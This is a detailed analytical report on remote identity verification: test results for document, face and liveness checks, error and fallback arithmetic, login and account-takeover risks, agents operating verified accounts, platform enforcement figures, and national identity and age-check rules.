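Face matching did much better. The 2025 round tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the thresholds, and five met stricter goals. However, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three failed to match more than half of genuine people. The best reported result was 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different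 people.

Those comparisons paired people at random, but a thief is likely to use the document of someone who resembles him. When DHS paired people of similar demographics, the median system's false match rate rose about elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates. With the same increase, a system that just met NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 for random pairs would wrongly match about 1 in 900 demographically similar pairs.

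Results for liveness checks fell between those for document checks and face matching. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes tests of 12 passive and six active systems. Eight of the passive systems rejected acceptably few genuine users, but only one was good enough at stopping attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Half of the active systems met the standard for stopping attacks. One of the active systems stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, just above the 5% limit, and took about 18 seconds.

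DHS designed these liveness tests around presentation attacks, such as showing the camera a mask or a picture on a screen. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a service would handle video that bypasses the camera.

Active checks also failed older people more often. In the earlier round, which involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, they failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over.

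Lighting and phones also affect how often these systems reject genuine people. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers. The suppliers had set the systems to reject 1% of genuine people, but they rejected an average of 4% in office light with staff helping, 8% when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and 14% in dim light. A few bad systems raised these averages, and the medians were 0%, 2% and 4%.

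Only one of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone in every condition. Another rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. The study didn't test attacks, but Howard and colleagues warn that an operator who sees many customers failing may loosen the settings, which lets in more attackers even in good light.

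### Errors across a whole check

DHS tested each step separately, but a genuine applicant has to pass all of them. If the document check wrongly rejects 10% of genuine applicants, the face match 1% and the liveness check 5%, and the errors are independent, 15.4% will fail at least one step (1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95).

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) found rates close to this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to the rest of the US government, recruited 3,991 people. Participants used their own phones to photograph their identity documents and faces for each of five commercial products, in random order. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. The last figure is for the product mentioned earlier that failed more than half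 of genuine people.

The study also compared groups by age, gender, race and skin tone. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often. For the most accurate product, no group's rejection rate differed from the average by more than chance could explain, and the researchers called that product equitable.

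This standard is looser than it sounds. The margin for the most accurate product ran from 6% to 15%, so the product could have passed even if one group's failure rate was more than 40% above the average. NIST requires biometric systems to perform no more than 25% worse for any group than for the whole population. Its rule covers only the biometric steps, so the two standards don't compare directly, but a product found "equitable" in this study doesn't necessarily meet NIST's. The margins were wide because the study had only 576 participants with the darkest skin tones. Three other products came close to the upper limit for that group.

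The true failure rates may be higher, because the study left out people who gave up before trying all five products. It also did not report how often the products accepted frauds, so the product with the fewest wrong rejections was not necessarily the best. The study did not show which step caused the failures, either. GSA's *Equity study on remote identity proofing* promised an analysis of the causes in fiscal year 2025, but GSA does not appear to have published one. A service that buys such a product should record which step each person fails, since better instructions may fix a blurred photo but won't help someone whose name doesn't match a state's records.

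### The people a check rejects

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to a service and 1% of them are frauds. A check that accepts 3% of the frauds and rejects 10% of the honest people admits 300 frauds and turns away 99,000 honest people. It also rejects 9,700 frauds, so 91% of the people it rejects are honest.

The table applies other error rates to the same applicants. For simplicity, it assumes that every fraudulent applicant uses a fake document and that the service only checks documents.

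| Error rates | Frauds admitted | Honest people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The example: 3% of frauds accepted, 10% of honest people rejected | 300 | 99,000 |
| NIST's limits for document checks: 10% and 10% | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Microblink in the 2025 tests: 0.88% and 3.15% | 88 | 31,185 |
| Incode in the 2025 tests: 13.79% and 0.6% | 1,379 | 5,940 |

Incode's system would admit 1,291 more frauds than Microblink's but reject 25,245 fewer honest people. Microblink's would be the better choice if one admitted fraud did more harm than about 20 wrongful rejections. That may well be true for a bank, but perhaps not for an agency paying small emergency grants.

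Rejected applicants need another way in, so the fallback matters as much as the main check. If all 108,700 people rejected in the first example use a fallback that wrongly accepts 10% of frauds, it admits another 970 frauds, more than three times as many as the main check did. To admit no more frauds than the main check, the fallback can accept at most 3.1% of the frauds that reach it. NIST requires the different routes through proofing to give comparable assurance overall, which rules out backing up a strict scan with a helpline whose staff accept whatever callers say.

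The cheapest fallback is to let the person try again. If attempts were independent, allowing three would cut the honest people rejected from 99,000 to 990 and raise the frauds admitted from 300 to about 870. In practice they are not. Someone with an old phone in a dim room will probably fail again for the same reason, and a forger can use the extra attempts to improve his fake. The service should therefore limit the number of tries and suggest a specific change, such as better light or another document.

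An applicant who can't pass a face check can instead return a code posted to a validated home address. NIST lets the code stay valid for 21 days within most of the United States, so this route is slow, and it doesn't suit people without a stable address. NIST also recommends that services provide trusted referees, who are trained staff able to make exceptions when someone lacks a document or has recently changed their name. An applicant reference, such as a social worker, can vouch for the applicant, but the service must first check the reference's identity to at least the same level.

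These routes take staff time. If referees spent 15 minutes on each of the 108,700 rejected applicants, they would need about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 full-time staff. Referees can also make mistakes or collude with applicants, and applicants could use generated faces to deceive them on video calls too. NIST requires services to record each referee's decision and the reason for any refusal, and to guard against collusion.

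NIST advises services not to tell rejected applicants which detail failed to match, because a thief could use the answer to correct stolen data. But honest applicants then don't know what to fix. A referee who can see the result may be able to help them without revealing what the records contain.

### Checking only some users

A service can reduce the number of wrongful rejections by checking fewer people. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, does this. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it is introducing checks for "a few use cases", and users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities or during safety and integrity checks. If 2% of a million users saw the prompt, a 10% rejection rate would affect about 2,000 people instead of 100,000. (The 2% is invented, as Anthropic gives no figure.)

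In Anthropic's identity check, the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, student cards or digital identity documents, including mobile driving licences, which NIST counts among the strongest kinds of evidence. Anthropic doesn't claim to follow NIST's identity assurance levels, and one photographed licence with a selfie would not reach level 2 (IAL2).

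An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example when it reviews an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own. This leaves fewer copies to steal, though Discord's breach showed that attackers can also get in through a supplier. Anthropic decides how long Persona can keep the data and says it doesn't train its models on the data.

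Users who fail can try again several times, use a different government document, or send Anthropic a form asking for help. This should deal with blurred photos and expired cards. Anthropic doesn't describe an alternative for people who have no government photo document, so they may have to submit the form and rely on its staff's decision.

Selective checks work only if the service can tell which uses are risky. Someone who avoids the capabilities that trigger a check may never be asked to verify their identity, and a person with several accounts could spread activity across them so that none attracts attention. An account whose user has never been asked to verify may still be only low-assurance.

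### A genuine person, then software

A later section covers tests of whether agents can pass identity checks by themselves, but an agent whose owner is willing to help doesn't need to. Ruiz can hold up her own licence, take her own selfie and read the letter that arrives at her home, then give an agent her password and leave it to list goods and answer buyers. Every step of the check would have produced a correct result, even though an agent now uses the account.

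Lower error rates would not fix this, because the check established only who applied. The marketplace still has Ruiz's name and could ask for another selfie before each payout. A match would be good evidence that she was there at that moment, but it would not show who had been running the account since the last selfie, or whether she had passed the account on to someone else, which the next section covers.

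## Logins, recovery and account transfers after the first check

The marketplace opened a seller's account for Ana Ruiz after checking her licence and her face, and it now relies on her login. How reliably the original check identifies the account holder a year later depends on what has happened to her password, phone and inbox.

### Why services check only once

Few services could afford to ask for a document and a selfie at every login. Suppose the marketplace has 20,000 sellers who each log in 100 times a year. Checking all two million logins at $1.50 each would cost $3 million a year. If the checks wrongly rejected genuine sellers 1% of the time, the site would turn them away 20,000 times a year.

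Texted codes are far cheaper than identity checks. Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed platform-safety specialists for Ofcom in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*. One put the cost of a texted code at about half a cent, or $10,000 for two million. An identity check cost about $1 and could put people off signing up.

The law often puts little pressure on services to repeat the first check. US banks, for example, must verify a customer's identity when she opens an account. After that, they must watch for suspicious activity and keep her details reasonably current, but they generally don't have to inspect her documents again.

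Credentials are also meant to carry forward the result of the first check, so the service doesn't have to repeat it. A hotel does much the same when it looks at a guest's passport once and then gives her a room key, which opens the door for anyone who has it.

### What a login proves

A correct password shows that whoever typed it knew the password. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The site stores the public key, while the private key stays on Ruiz's phone or in a cloud account that copies it to her other devices. When she logs in, the site sends a random value, she unlocks the private key with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and the phone signs the value. A valid signature shows that somebody unlocked a device holding the right key.

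That face check differs from the one at sign-up. The phone compares the user's face with the face enrolled on it, and sends the site only confirmation that the unlocking succeeded. The site receives no picture to compare with Ruiz's licence. If her brother unlocks the phone with her PIN, the site can't distinguish his login from hers.

Temoshok and colleagues grade logins on three authentication assurance levels (AALs). A "factor" in the table is something the user knows, has or is.

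| Level | What a login must show | Time before a new login | Idle time before the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | Control of one authenticator, such as a password | At most 30 days (recommended) | No limit required |
| AAL2 | Control of two different factors; the service must offer a phishing-resistant option | At most 24 hours (recommended) | At most 1 hour (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Control of two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that can't leave its device | At most 12 hours (required) | At most 15 minutes (recommended) |

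Every account with identity proofing must support at least AAL2, so a password alone isn't enough. Commercial services don't have to follow these rules, and many keep people signed in for much longer.

### One account, five events

The simplest event is an ordinary login. Ruiz unlocks her phone, and the marketplace receives a valid signature from a device it has on record.

Next, she closes the page and comes back an hour later without having to log in again. Her browser has kept a session cookie, a long random value that the site issued after the login, and sends it with each request. The site uses the cookie to recognize her browser, whoever is using it. Any activity resets the idle timer, so Ruiz could exceed a one-hour idle limit by going out to lunch, while an agent that checked for messages every ten minutes would keep the session open until the 24-hour limit.

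Then Ruiz loses her phone and has to recover the account. NIST recognises four main methods: a code she saved earlier, a code the service sends her, a code sent to a friend she has named, and repeated identity proofing. An emailed code can stay valid for 24 hours. For an AAL2 account, she must use two codes of different kinds, use one code and another working authenticator, or repeat the proofing.

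Many commercial services accept the emailed code alone. The result of the licence check then depends on the security of an inbox that was probably set up without identity proofing. If Ruiz lets an agent read her email to arrange deliveries, that agent can also receive the recovery codes for every account that uses the address.

In the fourth event, Ruiz sells or lends the account. She might share her password or let the other person add their own passkey, and a buyer will probably also change the email address and the payout account. Some passkey products have a sharing feature. Temoshok and colleagues advise agencies to assume that users may share any passkey that can be copied between devices, and they note that some providers encourage passkey sharing as a safer alternative to sharing passwords.

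Finally, Ruiz hands the account to an agent. She can give it her password or let it work in a browser where she is already logged in. Some services also issue an access token, which lets software use the account without the password. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token can remain valid long after the user has left.

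| Event | What the service observes | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary login | Correct password or passkey, familiar device | A relative who knows her PIN; an agent on her computer |
| Saved session | Valid cookie, no new login | Anyone or anything using her browser; a thief with a copied cookie |
| Recovery by email | Correct code, new password, often a new device | A thief or an agent with access to her inbox |
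| Sale or loan | Correct login, new device and location, perhaps new contact and payout details | Ruiz after moving house and replacing her phone; a thief who has taken over the account |
| Handover to an agent | Correct login or valid cookie, from her own browser or a remote computer | In her browser, Ruiz herself; on a remote computer, a buyer or a thief |

The service can usually detect that a device has changed, but the change can have an innocent or a criminal cause. An agent running in Ruiz's own browser may produce no change for the service to detect.

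### How often accounts change hands

Most available figures cover takeover, in which someone gets into an account without the owner's consent. Cifas, a fraud-prevention service to which British banks, phone companies and shops report cases, recorded more than 78,000 takeovers in 2025, 6% more than in 2024. About 90% involved mobile phone products, online shops or credit cards. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reports nearly 40,000 takeovers in the first half of 2026, up 5% on a year earlier. Takeovers at online shops rose by 84%, so some other kinds must have fallen.

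Unauthorised SIM swaps rose most sharply. In a swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls, and then receives the victim's login and recovery codes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports 4,109 cases in six months, an increase of 402%. Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud* reports that Cifas blames services' heavy reliance on phones to authenticate users.

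Americans reported losing $359.7 million to account takeovers in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), which cites reports to the FBI. That is about 2% of all the losses in the FBI's report. Both countries' figures leave out cases that nobody noticed or reported, and a hijacked social media account may be missing from both if its owner loses no money.

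Someone who steals an account also gains the trust it has built up. In one of Gurley and Allen's case studies, a fraudster takes over the account of a musician who bought advertising years earlier. The musician's payment method is still linked, so the fraudster can run ads at the musician's expense, and the account's verified status makes moderators' work harder.

Sales and loans of accounts are harder to count because neither party has a reason to report them. The closest figures concern money mules, people who let criminals move money through their bank accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 13,000 mule cases in Britain in the first half of 2026, up 69%. People under 30 were involved in 57% of them. Better detection and a new category for filing cases explain some of the rise. The figures don't show how many mules gave someone else their login and how many made the transfers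 themselves.

### Why a stronger login doesn't close the gap

Stronger logins do stop many thieves. A passkey works only on the website that created it, so Ruiz can't give it away on a fake copy of the marketplace. Gurley and Allen's interviewees considered multi-factor authentication highly effective against takeover, and thought even texted codes were much better than a password alone. They ranked physical security keys first, followed by authenticator apps, fingerprint or face checks on a device, and texted codes. Ranking authenticator apps above fingerprint checks is debatable, because a victim can type an app's code into a fake site, while a passkey unlocked with a fingerprint would not work there.

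All these methods depend on the owner wanting to keep other people out. If Ruiz wants to let someone in, she can read out a code, approve a prompt or share a passkey. If her key can't leave its device, she can still log in herself and let an agent use the session.

A strict login still makes sharing less convenient. At AAL3, a buyer would need either the physical key or Ruiz's help at least every 12 hours. That would be a serious burden for someone running hundreds of borrowed accounts, but Ruiz could easily log in twice a day for her own agent.

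### Binding an account to a device

An operator's first remedy is to make the login harder to copy. It can require a passkey that stays on one device, and tie the session cookie to a key on that device so that a stolen cookie won't work elsewhere. Temoshok and colleagues mention the second technique, device-bound session credentials, as an emerging standard.

Binding is less practical for the public than for a company's staff. A passkey can indicate whether it can move between devices, but many consumer devices can't prove what kind of key they hold. Temoshok and colleagues advise services open to the public not to require this proof, because people might use weaker methods instead. A seller who loses the phone holding her only key will also need account recovery, which may be the weakest route into her account.

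Ruiz must also be able to add a new phone, and an owner selling an account can use the same process to add the buyer's phone. NIST requires her to log in at a suitable level first, and requires the service to notify her separately that someone has added a device. The notice may help an owner whose account is under attack, but an owner selling the account already knows about the new device. The marketplace could also hold payouts for a few days after a new device appears, which would give a victim time to object. These measures don't affect an agent running on the phone or computer Ruiz already uses.

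### Step-up checks at risky moments

A step-up check asks for stronger evidence before a particular action. The marketplace might use one when a seller changes her payout account, withdraws an unusually large sum or replaces her contact details soon after recovery. If half of the 20,000 sellers changed their payout account each year, checking documents and faces at each change would cost $15,000 instead of $3 million. At the same 1% error rate, the marketplace would wrongly reject 100 sellers a year.

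How well a repeat check works depends on what it asks for. Asking for the passkey again would stop a thief who had only copied a cookie, but not a buyer who had his own passkey on the account. Asking for another texted code would not stop a thief who had taken over the phone number.

Step-up checks also suit an owner who uses an agent. The agent could answer buyers and post listings, while the marketplace asked Ruiz herself to approve any change to where the money goes. A later section covers formal ways to give an agent limited permissions.

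### Comparing a new face with the enrolled one

To check whether Ruiz still controls the account, the marketplace can ask for a live selfie and compare it with the one from her original check. Matching a new selfie only to a new document would be much weaker evidence, since someone who bought the account could use his own licence. NIST requires a service that repeats proofing during recovery to confirm that the result is consistent with the existing account. If the service has kept a good enough facial image or copy of the evidence, it can repeat only the verification step.

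Comparing a new selfie with the enrolled face should catch most people who bought or stole an account, subject to the error rates described in the previous section. It would miss an agent that uses the account between selfies. It would also miss a sale in which the seller agreed to come back for each selfie, though the buyer would then have to stay in touch with her and perhaps keep paying her.

Comparing a seller's face with the one checked at sign-up requires the marketplace or its supplier to keep facial data for as long as the account exists, so the marketplace could limit the comparison to sellers who receive large payouts. If it didn't check a face at sign-up, it has nothing to compare a later scan with. A first check three years later would identify whoever controls the account by then, and that person may have bought it the week before.

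### Watching behaviour between checks

Temoshok and colleagues allow services to monitor accounts between checks, using the timing and speed of activity, typing rhythm, browser settings, location and network address. A service can respond to these signals by asking for a new login or ending the session, but they don't raise a login's assurance level. The service must also include them in its privacy assessment, since a detailed record of how someone types and where they go is sensitive.

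Gurley and Allen's interviewees also cite changes of email address, phone number, payment card and language as signals, along with sudden jumps in advertising spending. They stress that one signal is never enough, because people move house, families share business accounts, and companies get new cards. A change of language has become less informative now that AI can translate a page.

Suppose 100 of the marketplace's 20,000 sellers have sold their accounts. In a given month, the site detects a change of device and location on 80% of the sold accounts and 5% of the others. If it flags every account with such a change, it will flag 80 sold accounts and 995 ordinary ones, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts will have been sold. If it also requires a second, independent signal with the same error rates, it will flag 64 sold accounts and about 50 ordinary ones, and 56% of the flagged accounts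 will have been sold. Real signals are seldom independent, though. Someone who moves abroad may change her phone, bank card and network address in the same week.

Agents make the results harder to interpret. Gorelov gives the example of a customer whose agent checks her balance daily and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Fraud systems built around human habits could misclassify these regular, automatic transfers. Blocking them would frustrate the customer, but a bank that learns to ignore them may miss similar transfers by a thief's software. Gorelov also warns that under US consumer rules a bank may not be liable for losses caused by an agent the customer authorised, so she may bear those losses if the bank treats the agent as hers.

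### Restricting and removing accounts

When the signals are strong enough, an operator can limit posting, freeze payments, ask for identification again or suspend the account. Gurley and Allen's interviewees regarded full suspension as a last resort, partly because it loses revenue and partly because it may harm the victim of a takeover. Returning the account to its owner is best in that case, but it takes a lot of work because the operator must avoid giving it back to the thief. Limiting the riskiest actions can reduce the damage while staff decide.

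The interviewees also said that platforms are reluctant to remove advertisers' accounts and that some wait until users complain. They said a platform might ban someone for one piece of illegal content yet tolerate 15 fraudulent posts. These are the impressions of a small group of specialists, and they concern accounts that bring in money.

Platforms' published totals give a very different impression. Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) says the company found 99.9% of the fourth-quarter accounts before anyone reported them. The two impressions could both be accurate, because software can catch huge numbers of crude fakes within minutes of sign-up while established accounts that pay for advertising get more lenient treatment.

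The 99.9% figure is also less impressive than it looks because it covers only accounts that Meta acted on. If a platform had 1,000 fake accounts, removed 500 and received no reports about the rest, it could report a proactive detection rate of 100%. Meta's estimate of the remaining fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users between those two quarters, even though removals rose by 59%.

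Definitions also make a large difference to counts of fake accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* excludes blocked sign-ups but includes personal profiles created for a business or a pet. TikTok's US operation removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and blocked another 64.8 million spam accounts from opening (Hutchinson 2026, *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*). Including the blocked accounts would make its total more than five times as large.

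Hutchinson notes that TikTok's increase over its previous report could mean either more spammers or better detection. The same ambiguity affects the count in PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*. VAB is a trade group for US television and video companies, which compete with Meta for advertising. Meta no longer publishes Facebook's monthly user numbers, so outsiders can't easily compare bans with the size of the service. These totals also don't show how many accounts had been sold or lent, or were run by agents. A real person's hijacked account may not count as fake.

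### People suspended by mistake

Large-scale removal can harm many people even when the error rate is low. If only 0.1% of Meta's 1.1 billion removals had been mistakes, Meta would have wrongly removed 1.1 million accounts in three months. Meta doesn't appear to publish the real error rate for account bans. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for enforcement in general, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was wrong by Meta's own measure.

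Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives mistaken removals as a share of all content on the two services, which it puts at less than 0.1%. Most content is never removed, so this figure would be tiny even if a large share of removals were wrong. Meta also said a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

Independent evidence is scarce because outside reviewers often can't see why a platform acted. Appeals Centre Europe reviews social media disputes under EU law. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. It had reviewed the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those, and disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it reviewed.

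The 35% comes from the few cases where a user chose to appeal and the platform supplied the evidence, so it isn't the error rate for suspensions in general. When a platform supplies no evidence, the centre can rule for the user by default, but its rulings aren't binding, so the user may win and still not get the account back. The centre can't take cases about hacked accounts, which excludes many people affected by takeover.

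MyJoyOnline reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta often reversed bans after the BBC raised them. The BBC may have picked the strongest cases, so these reversals may not be typical of bans overall.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a permanent ban. Many commenters said they couldn't appeal, got no explanation or saw no sign that a human had reviewed the decision, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the board agreed with the ban, which was on an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. But it called on Meta to give detailed reasons, disclose any automation, and offer appeals in which users can explain themselves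 and humans review difficult cases. It also suggested long but temporary suspensions for some serious violations.

Good identity records can make it easier to settle an appeal over who owns an account. If the marketplace suspends Ruiz's account because it thinks a thief has taken it over, she can take a new selfie for the marketplace to compare with the old one. A buyer who signed up with only an email address can show little more than access to the inbox, which the thief may also have. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that when a platform can't establish who the rightful owner is, it may permanently delete the account.

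## How national rules change what an identity check is worth

When a marketplace accepts a phone number or a bank account as evidence about a seller, it relies on another company's checks, and how thorough those checks were depends largely on national law. For example, an Australian phone company has to identify the person who buys a prepaid SIM card, but a British one doesn't. The same sign-up form can therefore collect useful evidence in one country and almost none in another.

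The table compares seven jurisdictions. The entries for India, China, Japan, Australia and individual US states mostly describe established laws and may not include changes made in 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Does a SIM card require identification? | Must platforms know names or ages? | Digital identity that private services can use | What banks must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | No federal rule | No general real-name rule; many states require age checks for pornography | No national system; some states issue mobile driving licences | Name, birth date, address and identification number |
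| EU | Varies: Germany requires it, the Netherlands doesn't | No general real-name rule; age checks proposed for new social media accounts | National wallets due by 24 December 2026 | Identity, under national laws until common rules apply in July 2027 |
| UK | No | Age checks for pornography; social media ban for under-16s announced | Certified private providers | Identity, using a reliable and independent source |
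| India | Yes | No general real-name rule; parental consent for using under-18s' data due in 2027 | Aadhaar, the national identity system, with official approval | An official identity document or Aadhaar |
| China | Yes, with a face scan | Yes, though users can display another name | Voluntary network identity, since July 2025 | Real name and identity document |
| Japan | Yes, for cards that can make calls | Dating services must check ages; no general real-name rule | Digital certificates on the My Number identity card | Identity document or digital certificate |
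| Australia | Yes | Social media platforms must take reasonable steps to keep out under-16s | A national scheme, due to open to private services by the end of 2026 | Identity, using reliable and independent information |

### What banks have to find out

A US bank must obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (31 CFR 1020.220, eCFR) also requires the bank to verify enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. The bank can finish verifying within a reasonable time after it opens the account.

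The bank chooses its methods based on the risk. It may inspect a passport or driving licence, compare the customer's details with a credit agency's records, or check references with another bank. The rule doesn't require the bank to compare the applicant's face with an ID photo. A thief with a stolen name, birth date and social security number might therefore pass a check that meets the legal minimum, and so might someone using a synthetic identity with a credit file. Many banks do more, but the marketplace can't tell which ones from an account number.

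The address may also not be the customer's own. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, confirms that a customer without a street address can give that of a relative or another contact. In some circumstances, a bank can also rely on another regulated institution's identity check, so the marketplace may be relying on a check that the bank did not do itself.

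The records are more useful after a fraud. A bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, but must keep its description of the document it relied on for only five years after making that record. Someone investigating a ten-year-old account should therefore find a name, but may not find the evidence that supported it.

In the EU, a single anti-money-laundering regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, replacing much of the national law that now governs identity checks. Banks will be able to verify customers with identity documents or with electronic identification at either of the top two of the EU's three assurance levels. The regulation also bans anonymous accounts at crypto firms, but a self-held wallet doesn't require an account at one.

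Under rules planned for April 2027, Japanese banks will generally have to verify remote customers by reading a document's chip or using a digital certificate, instead of relying on photographs of a document and a face. A bank account opened remotely under these rules should therefore be better evidence of identity than one that met only the US minimum.

### Digital identity for private services

The EU's Digital Identity Wallets would let the marketplace check a seller without photographing anything. A wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials, such as a national identity card or driving licence. Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок* describes how a customer would use one to hire a car or open a bank account. The customer scans a code, sees which details the company wants and approves the request with a fingerprint or face scan. The app then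 sends only those details.

Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that a wallet must meet the EU's highest assurance level and can prove one fact about its holder, such as being over 18, without disclosing a name or birth date. A marketplace that accepts the wallet could ask sellers for their names and ask buyers of kitchen knives only for proof of age.

EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but estimates differ widely on how many will do so. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported in October that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria said it would be late. Mediapool named only Bulgaria, Germany and the Netherlands as missing the deadline. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline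 nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* put Italy, France and Finland furthest ahead in September and gave 2028 as the earliest date for Sweden.

Much of this disagreement probably arises because sources define "ready" differently. An app that people can download may still lack functions or certification. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that no national wallet was listed as certified on the European Commission's register in November. It quotes an industry expert who thinks certification could take until late 2027. Banks must accept wallets from July 2027, and certain other private services must do so from 24 December 2027, so a service with European customers will need its existing document check for some time.

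A business also has to register before it can request data from wallets, and only businesses registered in an EU country can sign up. A US marketplace with European customers but no European company would therefore have to keep photographing those customers' documents.

Privacy is another concern. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that the first version of Germany's wallet will not support pseudonymous logins. A study for Germany's consumer federation found that services could link a person's activity by comparing the signed credentials they receive. *EU digital identity the law cannot fix what technology has broken*, from the digital rights group epicenter.works, says campaigners failed to win stronger tracking protections and a right to use pseudonyms. Sellers who must give their names anyway have less to lose from linking than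 people who only browse.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives legal backing to a trust framework, a set of rules that independent auditors use to certify private identity companies. Certified companies can join a public register, and public bodies may share information with them at a user's request so that they can check a claimed identity against official records. Most of the Act's remaining provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Ramsay's *UK Data Reform Becomes Reality* (2026). By September, pubs could accept certified digital identity as proof of age, according to Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases*. The framework covers checks of different strengths, so the marketplace can't tell from certification alone how thoroughly a company checked someone.

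China's network identity service, which is officially voluntary, gives a person a number and a digital certificate after a police-run app checks their identity document and face. A platform that accepts these credentials receives confirmation of the person's identity, usually without needing their name or document number. This leaves less for a thief to steal from the platform, but the state could learn which platforms people use because its central service handles the checks.

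### Age checks and real names

Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025, but did not prescribe a method. CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) describes a test with 50 accounts whose users gave their age as 16. The platforms asked none of them for proof. This suggests that typing in the minimum age is often enough to get through sign-up, though it doesn't show that the platforms ignored signs of a younger user, because 16-year-olds are allowed accounts. Australia has since doubled the maximum fines.

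In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar children under 13 from opening accounts, let those aged 13 and 14 use restricted accounts that their guardians set up, and let those aged 15 or over open their own. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, platforms would also have to verify the age of anyone opening a new account. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. It may also face challenges in national courts, since France's Constitutional Council blocked a similar French law in August.

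The Commission has built an app for these checks. It separates checking a person from granting access, as *X-rated Compliance Theater* recommended. A user proves their age once to an approved issuer, such as a bank or post office, and the app then gives each site only a yes or no. Each proof works only once, so sites can't use it to track someone.

The app can keep children out without exposing adults' names, but a platform couldn't use its proof of age alone to detect that ten accounts belonged to one adult. The app would therefore do little to stop an adult from opening accounts for a group of undeclared agents.

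Existing accounts would face a weaker test. Platforms would estimate these users' ages from evidence such as the account's creation date or payment information, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană încearcă* (2026). An account from 2010 almost certainly belonged at first to someone who is now an adult, but its current user may have bought it recently. If the law passes in this form, old accounts could become more valuable to anyone who wants to avoid the new check.

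LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the UK already requires age checks for pornography and has announced a social media ban for under-16s. In the US, the rules depend on the state. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. About half the states had similar laws by the end of that year. Laws on social media and app stores have fared worse in court, and a federal judge blocked Texas's app-store law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.

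None of these age laws requires a platform to learn its users' names, but China's real-name rules do. Many platforms meet the requirement by confirming a phone number, because Chinese phone companies must identify everyone who buys a SIM card. A texted code can therefore help the authorities in China find a named person, while in Britain it shows only that someone has access to the number. Even in China, the platform may not know the name, and the named person may have lent the phone to someone else.

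Some Western laws require names only from sellers. EU marketplaces must collect a business seller's name, address, payment account and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. A US law requires marketplaces to verify information about sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods in a year, totaling $5,000 or more. Neither law would cover most people selling their own old bicycles, so the marketplace in this example would still have to decide whether to identify them.

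### What SIM registration achieves

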